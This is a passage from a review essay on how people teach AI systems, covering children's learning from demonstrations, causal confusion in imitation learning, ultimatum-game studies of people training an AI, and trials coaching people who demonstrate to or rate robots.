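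A small calculation shows how much depends on the teacher. Suppose a toy has either one function or two, with equal probability, and an adult shows one. If the adult found it by accident and would have found only one in either case, the child has learned nothing about a second function and should still consider it 50% likely. If the adult is a teacher who always shows everything, the child can rule out a second function. Now suppose that a teacher whose toy has two functions leaves one of them out a fifth of the time. After seeing one function, the probability that there is only one is

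$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.2} \approx 0.83$$

A child who assumes that this teacher shows everything will be certain that nothing is left to find, and will be wrong one time in six. A pedagogy-assuming algorithm would make the same mistake if it treated a demonstration as complete when the teacher had run out of time. The children who saw the teacher break off avoided this mistake because they had reason to think the lesson was unfinished. A learning algorithm could avoid it only if the recording showed that the demonstration was incomplete and the algorithm's model of the human took this into account.

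The experiments with the toy also test natural pedagogy. The teacher who broke off used the same ostensive cues as the one who finished, yet the children whose lesson was interrupted went on to explore. In a second experiment, with 64 children, those who overheard an adult teaching another child discovered on average 0.75 other functions out of three, nearly as few as those taught directly (0.50). Those who overheard the adult teaching their own parent discovered 1.31. Children may assume that another child knows about as much as they do, whereas a lesson for a parent could leave out things the parent already knows.

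Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that ostensive cues are neither necessary nor sufficient for children to treat a demonstration as teaching. They acknowledge that the children may have paid less attention when the adult was teaching a parent. They also note that Csibra and Gergely's claims are about infants, who might rely on such cues at first and learn to look beyond them before preschool age.

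### Machines that copy too much

Imitation learners also pick up things that don't matter, but for a different reason. Psychologists use "causal confusion" to mean a child's mistaken belief that a useless step is necessary. In machine learning, the term means that a system bases its actions on something that accompanies the right action but isn't a reason for it.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a system learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light reliably predicts braking, so the system learns to brake when the light is on. When the system drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it fails to brake for pedestrians. A system trained without the dashboard in view has to learn from the road and drives better. They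 produced the same effect in video games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. Systems trained on these recordings played worse, although they had more information. Letting a system try things out or query an expert a few times helped it identify which cues mattered.

Larger data sets haven't removed the problem. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that robots trained on large collections of demonstrations still relied on irrelevant features of the scene. They attributed this partly to the way such collections combine many smaller sets that each contain little variety and differ greatly from one another. If one laboratory always records a task against the same background, for example, a robot can learn to recognise the task by the background. Neither study tested deliberate teaching, but both show that a regularity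 in the recordings can influence what a robot does even if it is irrelevant to the goal. Instructing people to exaggerate would also create regularities.

The loops that adults made in the coloured-tile experiment show how different kinds of learner can make mistakes. Suppose a teacher wants to show that an orange tile is safe. The teacher steps from a white tile onto the orange one and back three times, then steps onto the orange tile a fourth time and continues to the goal. The recording therefore contains three moves from orange back to white and one from orange towards the goal.

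A robot that is trained by behavioural cloning and sees only which tile it is on learns to go back from orange three times out of four. If it chooses its moves in these proportions, it will visit the orange tile four times on average, and more than ten times in about one run out of 18. If it always makes the most common recorded move, it will never reach the goal. A robot that also remembers its earlier moves could learn to loop exactly as often as the teacher did.

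An IRL algorithm treats the same loop as evidence about rewards. Suppose it considers three possibilities equally likely at first, namely that the orange tile is worth −2, 0 or 2, while an equally convenient white tile is worth 0. With β equal to 1, someone would choose orange 12%, 50% or 88% of the time. If the moves back to white carry no information, the probability that orange is worth 2 after four such choices is

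$$\frac{0.88^4}{0.12^4 + 0.5^4 + 0.88^4} \approx 0.91$$

The algorithm has correctly inferred that orange tiles are safe, but it has also wrongly treated the teacher's emphasis on them as a preference. With the limit that Ho and colleagues set, under which coloured tiles can't be worth more than 0, it would have assigned a probability of more than 99% to orange being harmless. Without that limit, the IRL robot will go out of its way to step on orange tiles even on a grid with a different layout, where the cloned robot has no recorded moves to rely on.

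## Experiments in which people know that their choices will train an AI

In the tile and puzzle-box experiments, the researchers chose what the demonstrator should convey. People who train an AI with their own choices can decide for themselves what to convey, and they may want the AI to learn something other than what they usually do. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied this with a bargaining game in which people's ordinary behaviour is well known.

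### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, two players can share a sum of money, here $10. The proposer suggests a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts; otherwise, neither gets anything.

Responders often turn down offers of less than about 30% of the total, although a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero. Someone who rejects $2 of $10 gives up $2 to stop the proposer from getting $8. One prominent theory is that people do this because unfair offers make them angry.

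In the first experiment of 2023, Treiman and colleagues analysed data from 213 people. Everyone played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI as the proposer and half with another person. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted those up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. In every round, this group saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The 103 people in the control group were told nothing about training.

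People in the training group rejected more of the unfair offers, while the two groups responded similarly to fair offers. The larger difference on unfair offers than on fair ones is unlikely to be due to chance (F = 8.97, p = 0.003). The reported statistics imply a moderate effect, with the groups' acceptance of unfair offers differing by roughly 0.36 standard deviations.

Whether the proposer was an AI or a person made no measurable difference. *Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes et al., 2024) also found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. Treiman later told Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* that "simply introducing the idea of AI into the interaction was enough" to change behaviour, but the control group also played against an AI, and its results suggest that the change came from the idea of training one.

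### What people gave up

Participants had very little money at stake. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost a participant 15 cents if that round was picked, which had a one in 24 chance. If all six amounts appeared equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer lost an average of 5 cents over the whole experiment.

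The later session paid 15% instead of 5%. If the trained AI offered $5 there instead of $3, the participant would gain 30 cents. Rejecting unfair offers could therefore have earned participants more money overall, and the first experiment can't distinguish this financial motive from a wish to make the AI fair.

The second experiment, with more than 300 people, added a group who knew that only other participants would meet the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group did. The differences from the control group were roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, larger than in the first experiment.

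Direct personal gain can't explain this result, but Treiman and colleagues mention that indirect self-interest might. People may have trained a fair AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. Treiman and colleagues also suspect that people might be less principled if the stakes were higher, because earlier studies found that responders then accept more unfair offers.

### A clearer message or a different one

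In the tile experiment, people who were asked to teach took detours to show which colours were safe, but the facts they were conveying stayed the same. The responders may also have changed their behaviour to convey the same preferences more clearly. Someone who slightly dislikes a $2 offer might sometimes accept it in ordinary play but always reject it when an AI is learning, to make that dislike clear. Or the responders may have wanted the AI to learn a stricter standard than the one they usually apply.

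We can use the noisy-rationality formula to tell these apart. Suppose that for one person, accepting $4 is worth 1 more than rejecting it, accepting $2 is worth 1 less, and the rationality parameter β is ordinarily 1. If they show the same preference more consistently, they act as if β were 2. If they instead teach a stricter norm, β stays at 1, but they act as if accepting either offer were worth 1 less than before.

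| | Accepts $2 | Accepts $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 27% | 73% |
| Same preference, shown more consistently | 12% | 88% |
| Stricter norm | 12% | 50% |

Responses to the $4 offer, unlike responses to the low offer, can show which of the two kinds of teaching people are doing. People who only want to be clearer should accept the $4 offer more often, since they mostly like it, while people who teach a stricter norm should accept it less often.

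In the first 2023 experiment, the groups accepted $4 equally often, which doesn't settle whether people training an AI display their usual preference more clearly or display a different one. In the second, both training groups accepted $4 less often than the controls did. Responders usually accept such offers, so this difference is hard to explain as a clearer display of the same preference. It suggests that people displayed a different preference, at least in that experiment.

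If people change their choices because they know the choices will train an AI, a learner that treats those choices as normal behavior would estimate the wrong preference, and more recordings of the same kind would only make it more certain. Correcting for the change is also difficult, because a learner that assumes the person is teaching would recover the norm the person wanted to teach and would need other evidence to find out how that person normally behaves.

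### Teaching a norm or reacting to a reminder

Treiman and colleagues initially concluded that people want AI to be fair and will pay to make it so. But a message about training could also lead people to reject more offers without thinking about what the AI will learn, by drawing their attention to fairness or making them feel watched.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments that addressed some of these possibilities. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the researchers removed the webcam picture in one experiment, and people who were training the AI still rejected more unfair offers, so the picture was not necessary for the effect. But people still knew that an AI would learn from their answers, and this alone may make some of them feel observed.

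In a second session two or three days later, the researchers told participants that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not. This result is more surprising, because someone who rejects $2 only to teach an AI has no reason to continue once the training ends.

The new behaviour may have become a habit, as Treiman and colleagues concluded, but the first session took only about five minutes, which is little time to form one. People may instead have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent, or come to believe that low offers are unacceptable. Opinions about fairness do seem open to change in this game. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, participants responded to offers before and after learning about another person's preferences, and what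 they learned changed their own tolerance of unequal splits.

If people have formed a habit of rejecting low offers, it should be strongest in the same game on the same kind of screen, whereas a changed opinion about fairness should also affect how they divide money as the proposer. Either way, the changed behaviour could affect later recordings, including those a developer collects as a sample of ordinary behaviour, and perhaps how the same people review an AI's work.

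The researchers had not asked participants why they made their choices. Kool suggested in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the experiment might simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," Kool said.

### When fairness doesn't pay

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three experiments in which the AI would learn to respond to offers. Some participants expected to make offers to it in a later session, which gave them a selfish reason to accept low offers while training it. Others trained an AI that would respond to other people's offers.

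If the AI learns to accept $2, its trainer can offer it $2 in the later session and keep $8, but if it learns to reject everything below $4, the trainer can keep at most $6. Accepting a low offer while training the AI therefore earns the trainer money at the time and lets the trainer keep more later as the proposer.

Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. The result is strong evidence that people weren't calculating how to earn the most. But someone could also think carefully and decide that an AI should turn down insulting offers, even if this makes it a less profitable opponent.

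Other research shows that people have opinions about how an AI should behave in this game. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models (2026)*, people judged what was appropriate when a language model bargained for someone. They thought rejecting another person's offer was as appropriate for the model as for the person it represented, and they disapproved when the model made offers that were unfair to that person. People with such views could reject low offers to teach those views to an AI.

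However, responders can reject a low offer without thinking about consequences. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* found evidence that emotion can be enough. A rejection therefore looks the same whether the person was teaching, following a principle or just annoyed.

### People who read the details

The best evidence that people need to think about the training comes from *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), a study of consent. Some participants could choose whether their answers would train an AI, and some could read how the AI would use those answers. Most agreed to the training, but most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

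The people who agreed without reading didn't change their choices, which suggests that a mention of AI training isn't enough to make people think about fairness. The finding fits better with people acting on what they think the AI will learn. But those who read the details may instead have changed their choices because reading made them think more about fairness.

The participants also chose whether to read the consent form, and those who read it may be more careful or more principled to begin with. Suppose a fifth of people are readers who always reject 70% of unfair offers, and everyone else always rejects 50%, so the information has no effect on anyone. A group that knows nothing about training would contain both kinds of people and reject 54% on average. Compared with this group, the readers would seem to have changed a good deal and the others hardly at all, which is the pattern Treiman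 and colleagues found.

A second experiment compared brief and detailed information. People spent about the same time reading each version, and their behaviour changed by a similar amount. Adding more detail to a consent form therefore seems unlikely to change the effect much.

These studies make it very likely that knowing their choices will train an AI can change what people choose, and unlikely that money is the main reason. They don't establish how much of the change is deliberate teaching. Researchers could learn more by using only half of the rounds, in random order, to train the AI and telling people which rounds those are. Deliberate teachers should be stricter in those rounds than in the others, although a habit could carry over. Another group could read a reminder about fairness that doesn't mention AI. If this group's choices changed just as much, there would be little reason to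 think that teaching was involved.

It would also help to tell people how the AI learns. Participants in 2023 had to guess whether the AI would copy their sense of fairness or try to maximise its own earnings. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would reject even more offers if they knew it was trying to maximise its earnings.

### Evidence from outside bargaining

No published experiment seems to have repeated this comparison outside the ultimatum game. A norm of fairness is easy to apply in that game, since any responder can see that $2 out of $10 is a poor offer. It is unclear whether people would change their behaviour as much when training an AI to write emails or load a dishwasher, where it is less obvious what they ought to do.

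The closest laboratory evidence comes from four studies in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider (2026)*, in which 1,305 people chose between taking one box and taking two. One box held a guaranteed reward, and the contents of the other depended on what an AI had predicted the person would do. Some people left the guaranteed reward behind, as if the AI already knew what they would choose. This shows that people's beliefs about an AI can change their choices even when they lose money as a result, but the participants were not trying to teach the AI anything.

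People also try to influence what everyday technology learns from them. In a St. Louis Post-Dispatch article that GovTech republished, Treiman described swiping quickly past some videos so that a social media service would show fewer of them. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* argues that strategic behaviour can also greatly affect which human-created works end up in training data. None of these cases has a control group of people who didn't know about the training, so we can't tell from them how much people change their behaviour when they do know, or how common this is.

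### An ideal or a habit

Whether a developer should try to stop people from behaving differently when they train an AI depends on what the AI is for. Suppose people normally accept an offer of $3 out of $10 four times in five, and always accept $5. An AI designed to keep as much money as possible would offer $3, because it would keep $5.60 on average, compared with $5 if it offered $5. If people who know they are training the AI accept $3 only three times in five, the average calculated from their choices is $4.20, so the AI would offer $5 instead.

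The people who receive these offers are better off with the AI that learned from the changed behaviour. But the training data are wrong for a company that wants to predict what its customers will accept, and once people go back to their usual behaviour, each offer is 60 cents higher than it needs to be.

People often have good reasons to want a machine to do better than they do. *Recognising the importance of preference change (2022)* discusses meta-preferences, which are preferences about what one's preferences should be. Someone who gives in to unfair offers may wish they didn't, and may prefer an assistant that bargains the way they would like to. If so, their choices while training it can be a better guide to what they want than their usual behaviour.

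But an AI that learns ideal behavior can do badly when everyone else follows their habits. Treiman's example is a self-driving car that learns from people who drive especially carefully because they know they are training it. Drivers in St. Louis often run short yellow lights, so a car that always stops could be more dangerous there than one that drives like the locals. In the article that GovTech republished, Treiman suggested that an AI driving in St. Louis might have to learn to run them too.

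The ideals people show may also depend on how little they lose by showing them. A participant who turned down $2 in these experiments gave up a fraction of a cent on average. An AI that learned from such choices might turn down an offer on someone's behalf when a month's rent is at stake. People also disagree about ideals more in some other settings than they do in this game. Treiman and colleagues mention the allocation of donated kidneys, where people may prioritize the patients who have waited longest, the youngest patients or the most urgent cases. If each person teaches their own rule, the AI may learn an average that none of them would endorse.

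A developer who needs to know both people's habits and their ideals can record what they do in ordinary use and separately ask them what they would want the system to do. Direct questions can be quite informative. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems (2024)* describes research in which people's answers about how willing they are to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude to risk and predicted their choices in laboratory experiments with real money. With both kinds of evidence, the developer can at least see where people's ideals and habits differ. If people only make choices that they know will train the AI, a low rate of acceptance could reflect either their ideals or their habits.

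## Trials of coaching people who demonstrate to robots

People in the bargaining experiments chose what the AI should learn, and nobody told them how to teach it. In trials with robots, researchers usually set the task, so they can measure how well people convey it and whether feedback or advice helps them improve.

### How novices teach without help

*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) proposed two measures of a teacher's performance. Efficacy is the share of a task's situations that the robot can handle after the lesson. Efficiency is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations. If a robot can handle 90% of situations after nine demonstrations, the teacher's efficacy is 90% and their efficiency is 10%.

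Teachers can make several kinds of mistakes. They can give an incorrect demonstration, for example by picking up a different plant from the one they meant to. They can give a redundant demonstration (Sena and Howard call it "ambiguous"), which adds little because it resembles earlier ones. This suggests that the teacher underestimates what the robot has learned. Teachers can also stop too early and leave undemonstrated states, which are situations the robot still can't handle. This suggests that they overestimate what it has learned.

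In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm through a maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, and the researchers tested it from 140 points. Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven taught the robot reasonably well. In another condition, a map shown after each demonstration marked the robot's successful paths in green and its failures in red. With the map, everyone got the robot close to full coverage, and median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%.

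A third condition gave people the map and rules for using it, such as starting the next demonstration near a success, in the area with the most failures. Their median efficiency was 14%, not significantly different from that of people who had only the map. Knowing what the robot could do helped people a good deal, but the rules added little.

Sena and Howard put the gain from the map at about 180%, but 13.4% is 1.8 times 7.6%, an increase of 76%. Everyone taught under all three conditions, and the paper doesn't report varying the order of the conditions, so practice may also have contributed to the gain.

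The second experiment took place at a plant nursery, where 36 workers taught a larger robot arm to remove plants from a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. Each worker taught the task three times, for up to 15 minutes, with one of four kinds of feedback. The last two columns are totals for each group of nine workers.

| Feedback during the lesson | Mean efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Undemonstrated states |
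|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| Robot repeats the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Robot tries plants the teacher chooses | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Robot tries the corner plants and the middle one | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

Only the set of five test plants clearly helped, making teaching about 1.7 times as efficient as in the other groups (the paper's "169%"). People who chose the tests themselves did little better than those without feedback, so novices may need help with testing a robot as well as teaching it. Watching the robot repeat the last demonstration didn't show people what else it could do, though nobody in that group demonstrated the wrong plant.

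The feedback made each demonstration more useful, but it did not produce a more capable robot by the end of the lesson. The robots taught by the most efficient teachers failed on the most plants. If the totals cover all three sessions, they failed on about 31% of plants, compared with 18% in the group without feedback. Each test took about 25 seconds, so running five after every demonstration took about two minutes each time, in a 15-minute lesson. Sena and Howard suggest that people either ran out of time or stopped too soon.

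### Telling people the best strategy

Researchers had earlier tried simply getting people to use a good strategy. *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, by Cakmak and Thomaz, describes two experiments. In the first, people taught a robot a concept without any instructions on teaching, and they fell short of the best strategy in several ways. In the second, the researchers tried to elicit that strategy, and people could teach much faster when they used it. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) later proposed that algorithms for computing good lessons could help people teach.

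Instructing people works well when the best strategy is easy to put into words. The best way to demonstrate a movement to a robot is often hard to describe, because the most informative demonstration depends on the mathematics of the learning algorithm. Later researchers therefore let people practise and gave them feedback on each attempt.

### Turning machine teaching into a score

A designer who uses machine teaching for coaching picks a practice task whose right answer is known. A program computes what would make a demonstration of this task informative, compares the person's attempt with that standard, and shows them the difference before they try again.

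Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, coached people to give demonstrations for a simulated pendulum with a motor. The robot had to learn how strongly the motor should respond to the pendulum's position and to its speed. Two demonstrations are enough in principle to find these two numbers, just as two equations are enough to solve for two unknowns. But every demonstration contains some error, and if the two demonstrated situations are too similar, a small error can greatly change the solution.

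The researchers represent each situation as an arrow whose direction depends on the pendulum's position and speed. If both arrows have length one and the angle between them is ω, the teacher's score is

$$s = 100 \, |\sin \omega|$$

Arrows at right angles score 100. If the demonstrated motor forces contain random errors with standard deviation σ, and the algorithm barely shrinks its estimates, the expected squared error in the two learned numbers is

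$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{\sin^2 \omega}$$

The typical error is therefore inversely proportional to the score. Compared with a score of 100, the error is twice as large at a score of 50 and almost six times as large at a score of 17, the score for arrows only 10 degrees apart.

Aoyama and Howard randomly assigned 32 people to a coached group or a control group. Participants chose two situations with sliders, and the program supplied the correct motor forces, with some random error. In one phase, the coached group saw a score for their choice and could revise it as often as they liked. Their scores rose by an average of 39 points, while the control group's fell by 4. The robot's movements also became more accurate, but the difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = 0.062). The claim that coaching helps people choose better examples is well supported, but the benefit to the robot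 is less certain than the paper's headline figure of "up to 66.5%" less error suggests.

When coached people could no longer see the score, they lost most of their improvement on the task they had practised, scoring only 3 points above their starting level. On a second task, for which they had never seen a score, they scored 35 points above their starting level, while the control group hardly changed. This is puzzling, because someone who had learned to choose very different situations should have done so on both tasks. The study was small, and one of these results may be due to chance.

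### Showing people the right action

Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, coached people on what to do in a situation instead of which situation to choose. They split the robot's possible error into two parts:

$$\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta\| \le \left\| (\Phi^\top \Phi + \lambda I)^{-1} \Phi^\top \right\| \, \|u - \bar{u}\|$$

The left side is the distance between the numbers the robot learns and the correct ones. The first term on the right depends on the situations in the lesson, which the matrix Φ describes, and on the algorithm's setting λ. The second term is the difference between the person's actions, *u*, and the correct ones, *ū*. The program chose the situations, so the person only had to reduce the second term. Each person drew an arrow for the robot's next action, and those in the coached group then saw the correct arrow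 beside their own.

The researchers ran the experiment once with a simulated robot arm and once with a real one, with 32 different people each time. They randomly assigned people to coaching or to the same amount of practice without the correct arrows. Everyone taught the arm to move to a line, practised moving it to a point, and then taught it to move to a line again. The percentages show how much lower the robot's error was than it had been with the coached group before practice.

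| | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Point, at the end of coaching | 69% | 88% |
| Point, after coaching | 51% | – |
| Line, after coaching | 50% | 77% |

The paper's headline figures are 78.83%, the average of the first row, and 63.69%, the average of the last row. People could still see the correct arrows during the phase that produced the first figure, so the 51% is a better guide to what they could do alone. The paper gives no such percentage for the real arm, but the coached group also kept a clear advantage over the control group there.

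The control groups saw the robot perform what it had learned, but this wasn't enough to help them improve reliably. At first, people tended to draw large arrows pointing towards the target, with or without coaching. Coaching reduced this natural exaggeration, while people without it mostly adjusted the direction of their arrows but not the length. With the real arm, the correct action was to move a fifth of the remaining distance. An arrow drawn all the way to the target makes the goal obvious to a human observer, but it teaches this robot to move there in one step.

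The line was a rather easy test of whether the skill transfers, because the correct action was again to move a fifth of the remaining distance, this time towards the nearest point on the line. People could therefore apply the proportion they had just learned without becoming better teachers in general.

### Coaching people to give rewards

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, applied the method to people who rate a robot's actions. Participants saw the position of a robot's gripper and a possible move, and used a slider to set the reward for it. The robot then worked out how to act from eight of these ratings. While practising, the coached group also saw a blue bar that marked the ideal rating. For the task of reaching a point, it was

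$$-0.01 \, (d^2 + m^2)$$

where *d* is the gripper's distance from the target and *m* is the length of the move, both in millimetres. A gripper 30 mm from the target that moves 40 mm should therefore get −25, whichever way it moves. The direction doesn't matter because the algorithm works out for itself that getting closer leads to better ratings later. In one exercise, a move that lands exactly on the target gets the lowest rating, because it is also the largest move. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this is counterintuitive, but they wanted to discourage large moves that might damage the robot.

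The exercises introduced the formula gradually. People first learned to give equal ratings at equal distances, then saw how the direction, the distance and the size of the move affected the rating, and finally rated random combinations. Ten people practised with the blue bar and ten without it.

For the coached group, the robot's average deviation from the ideal path fell by 89% on the practised task (p = 0.013). On the second task, reaching a line, it fell by 70%, which the abstract presents as an improvement on skills people hadn't seen in training. But that drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). There is much stronger evidence that people's ratings on the second task moved closer to the ideal, by 64%. All these percentages compare the coached group with its own results before practice. The control group did not improve significantly on either task.

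Sun and colleagues suggest that the robot's results on the line are unclear because several ways of reaching it earn the same reward. This could explain why the paths varied, but not why the total reward did not improve significantly either (p = 0.16). With ten people in the group, the experiment was probably too small to show whether the reward improved.

The researchers also coached ten other people to demonstrate the correct actions instead of rating them. Demonstrations led to more accurate movements than ratings over periods of up to about 2.8 seconds for the point and 0.7 seconds for the line, but to less accurate movements over longer periods. A designer should therefore choose between demonstrations and ratings before coaching people.

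The studies from 2021 to 2025 tested people soon after they had practised. In their 2026 study of coaching through a headset, Sun and colleagues set out to test whether people would still teach better two months later without a refresher. The tests cover new objects, related tasks and tasks with several valid solutions. In each test, a new robot learns from scratch, so any lasting advantage has to come from the person.

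### Letting teachers see what the robot expects

A robot can also give feedback during the real lesson, without a practice task. In a 2019 study by Huang and colleagues, 87 people online taught a simulated character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Everyone first taught without feedback. Then, each time they picked an object, the character moved to the bin it predicted for that object.

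The effect of the feedback depended on what the character expected at the start. Some characters started with a strong expectation that everything belonged in the nearest bin. The feedback showed people this mistake, so they gave more examples from the outer ring, and the character became more accurate. The feedback did not affect the accuracy of characters without this expectation, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

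Other characters could not take shape into account, so they could never learn the rule for the outer ring. People teaching these characters gave more examples once they had feedback, and the characters became less accurate. But the people also got a more realistic idea of what the characters had learned about that rule. Feedback can thus help people recognise that a robot can't learn something, even if it doesn't help them teach it.

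In a trial with a real robot, the robot gave feedback by looking at the bin where it expected the object to go. The researchers told none of the 17 participants what the gaze meant. Nine worked it out, and their robots learned better with the feedback. The others thought the robot was watching them or nodding, and the feedback didn't help them.

A robot can change people's teaching even when it isn't learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) examined 20 studies and compared when each robot learned with when it appeared to learn. In some of the studies, including *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, the robots only followed a script, but their gaze and reactions led people to exaggerate their demonstrations and adjust their timing.

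Dallas and colleagues also found that people tend to give redundant demonstrations when a robot learns only after the lesson and they can't see what it knows. Their review was not systematic, and the studies differed too much to show how large these effects are. But the review gives designers a reason to make a robot's reactions reflect what it has learned, because a robot that nods at everything may encourage people to put in effort that doesn't change what it learns.

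### Feedback for people who collect data

Companies that train robots need many demonstrations, often from people who are new to operating robots. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives an operator written advice after each demonstration. One AI model follows the robot's progress in the video. Other measures detect jerky movement, stalls, unnecessary opening and closing of the gripper, and movements close to the robot's limits. A language model turns the results into advice on what went wrong, when it happened and what to change. For example, it may suggest holding an object by its far edge so the robot's other hand has room to take it.

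In a check on 100 recordings, the software recognised 24 of 28 failures and wrongly classed two of the 72 successes as failures. The researchers then ran a trial with three novices, only one of whom received advice. On a task of passing an object between a humanoid robot's hands, that operator succeeded in 87% of 30 attempts, while the other two succeeded in 67% and 53%.

With so few people, these differences may simply reflect ability. An attempt counted as a success if it had at most three errors, and the same software gave the advice and detected the errors. The operator may therefore have partly learned to avoid what the software counts as errors. Narayanan and colleagues didn't train a robot on the demonstrations, so the study doesn't establish that the demonstrations were more useful. The software also treats stalls as flaws, so a teacher who paused to emphasise a step would get a lower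 score. Penalising pauses may suit a robot that copies movements, but it would discourage a signal that another kind of learner could use.

*EgoGuide* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that guidance can help the robot. People record tasks with a handheld gripper while wearing a headset. Before each recording, the headset displays three scores for how much the scene, the view from the gripper and the gripper's position differ from earlier recordings. The person can then rearrange the objects or start from somewhere else. This took an average of 4.3 extra seconds per recording.

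The researchers trained the same kind of robot system separately on guided and unguided recordings, then ran 20 trials with each version. The table gives success rates without guidance, then with it.

| Task | 100 recordings | 200 recordings | 300 recordings | 400 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a box | 25%, 30% | 40%, 65% | 50%, 95% | 70%, 100% |
| Sort two peppers | 0%, 0% | 10%, 50% | 15%, 60% | 50%, 75% |
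| Put garlic in a drawer | 0%, 0% | 0%, 15% | 0%, 35% | 0%, 50% |

Each rate comes from only 20 trials, but guidance led to better results in every comparison with at least 200 recordings. For the peppers, 200 guided recordings worked as well as 400 unguided ones. The scores may not explain all of the improvement, because people who used the system could also start recording in the middle of a task, which gave the robot more varied examples of the later steps. The paper doesn't report how many people made the recordings, or whether they would choose varied situations without the headset.

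In the 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, robots learned best from consistent demonstrations. That finding is compatible with the results above if people should vary the situation but handle each one in much the same way. A robot can learn where to reach from seeing peppers all over the table, but if it sees five ways of grasping the same pepper, it may not learn any of them well.

### What the designer must already know

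Some of this feedback is possible only because the designer knows the right answer. Zhu and colleagues' correct arrows and Sun and colleagues' blue bar come from a target that the researchers chose, and participants had to convey that target rather than a preference of their own.

Suppose someone minds large moves only half as much as the designer does. If the gripper is 30 mm from the target and moves 40 mm, the designer's ideal rating is −25, but this person's own would be

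$$-0.01 \left( 30^2 + \frac{40^2}{2} \right) = -17$$

If the person learns to match the blue bar, their error falls from 8 to 0 by the designer's measure but rises from 0 to 8 when measured against what the person wants. The trial would count as a success, although the robot had moved further from the person's preference.

Aoyama and Howard point out that people often know a skill only implicitly, so no one can compute the ideal demonstrations for it. They propose coaching people on tasks with known answers, in the hope that they will then teach other tasks better. This is a sensible plan, but it depends on people learning something more general than the answer to the practice task. The tests so far can't establish that, because in 2024 the correct proportion was the same for the point and line tasks, and in 2025 the same formula gave the ideal ratings for both, with the distance to the line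 in place of the distance to the point.

Other kinds of feedback require less knowledge of the right answer.

| Feedback | What the designer must know |
|---|---|
| Correct actions or ratings (Zhu and colleagues; Sun and colleagues) | The right answer in each practice situation |
| Advice in words (Narayanan and colleagues) | What good demonstrations by an expert look like |
| Map of successes and failures (Sena and Howard) | What counts as success |
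| Score for the choice of situations (Aoyama and Howard) | Which features of a situation matter |
| Scores for novelty (Xu and colleagues) | How to measure whether situations are similar |
| The robot's expected next action (Huang and colleagues) | Which features of a situation matter |

The last three still let people decide what the robot should do. The program may suggest demonstrating near the laptop, but it doesn't specify how far the robot should stay from it. This kind of help is safer when nobody knows a person's preference in advance. However, a novelty score may lead people to demonstrate in situations that will never occur, and a robot can't learn a preference that depends on a feature it lacks.

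A trial could test whether coaching also helps people convey preferences that the designer doesn't share. The researchers would coach everyone with the same blue bar, then privately ask half of them to teach a robot that large moves are fine. If the robots taught by that half still learned to avoid large moves, the coaching would have taught people the designer's preference instead of how to express a different one.

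## Trials of instructing people who compare behaviours

People who give preference labels only say which of two behaviours is better, so a coach can't show them a correct movement or rating to match. But the algorithm's model of how people compare behaviours can still be wrong. Researchers usually respond by looking for a model that fits people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead taught people to compare behaviours in the way the model assumes.

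### Two formulas for one choice

The participants compared short clips of a van driving through a grid. In the simplest version of the game, the van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Most algorithms assume that people compare such clips by partial return, *R*, the reward collected during the clip. These algorithms use partial return as the clip's reward in the noisy-rationality formula.

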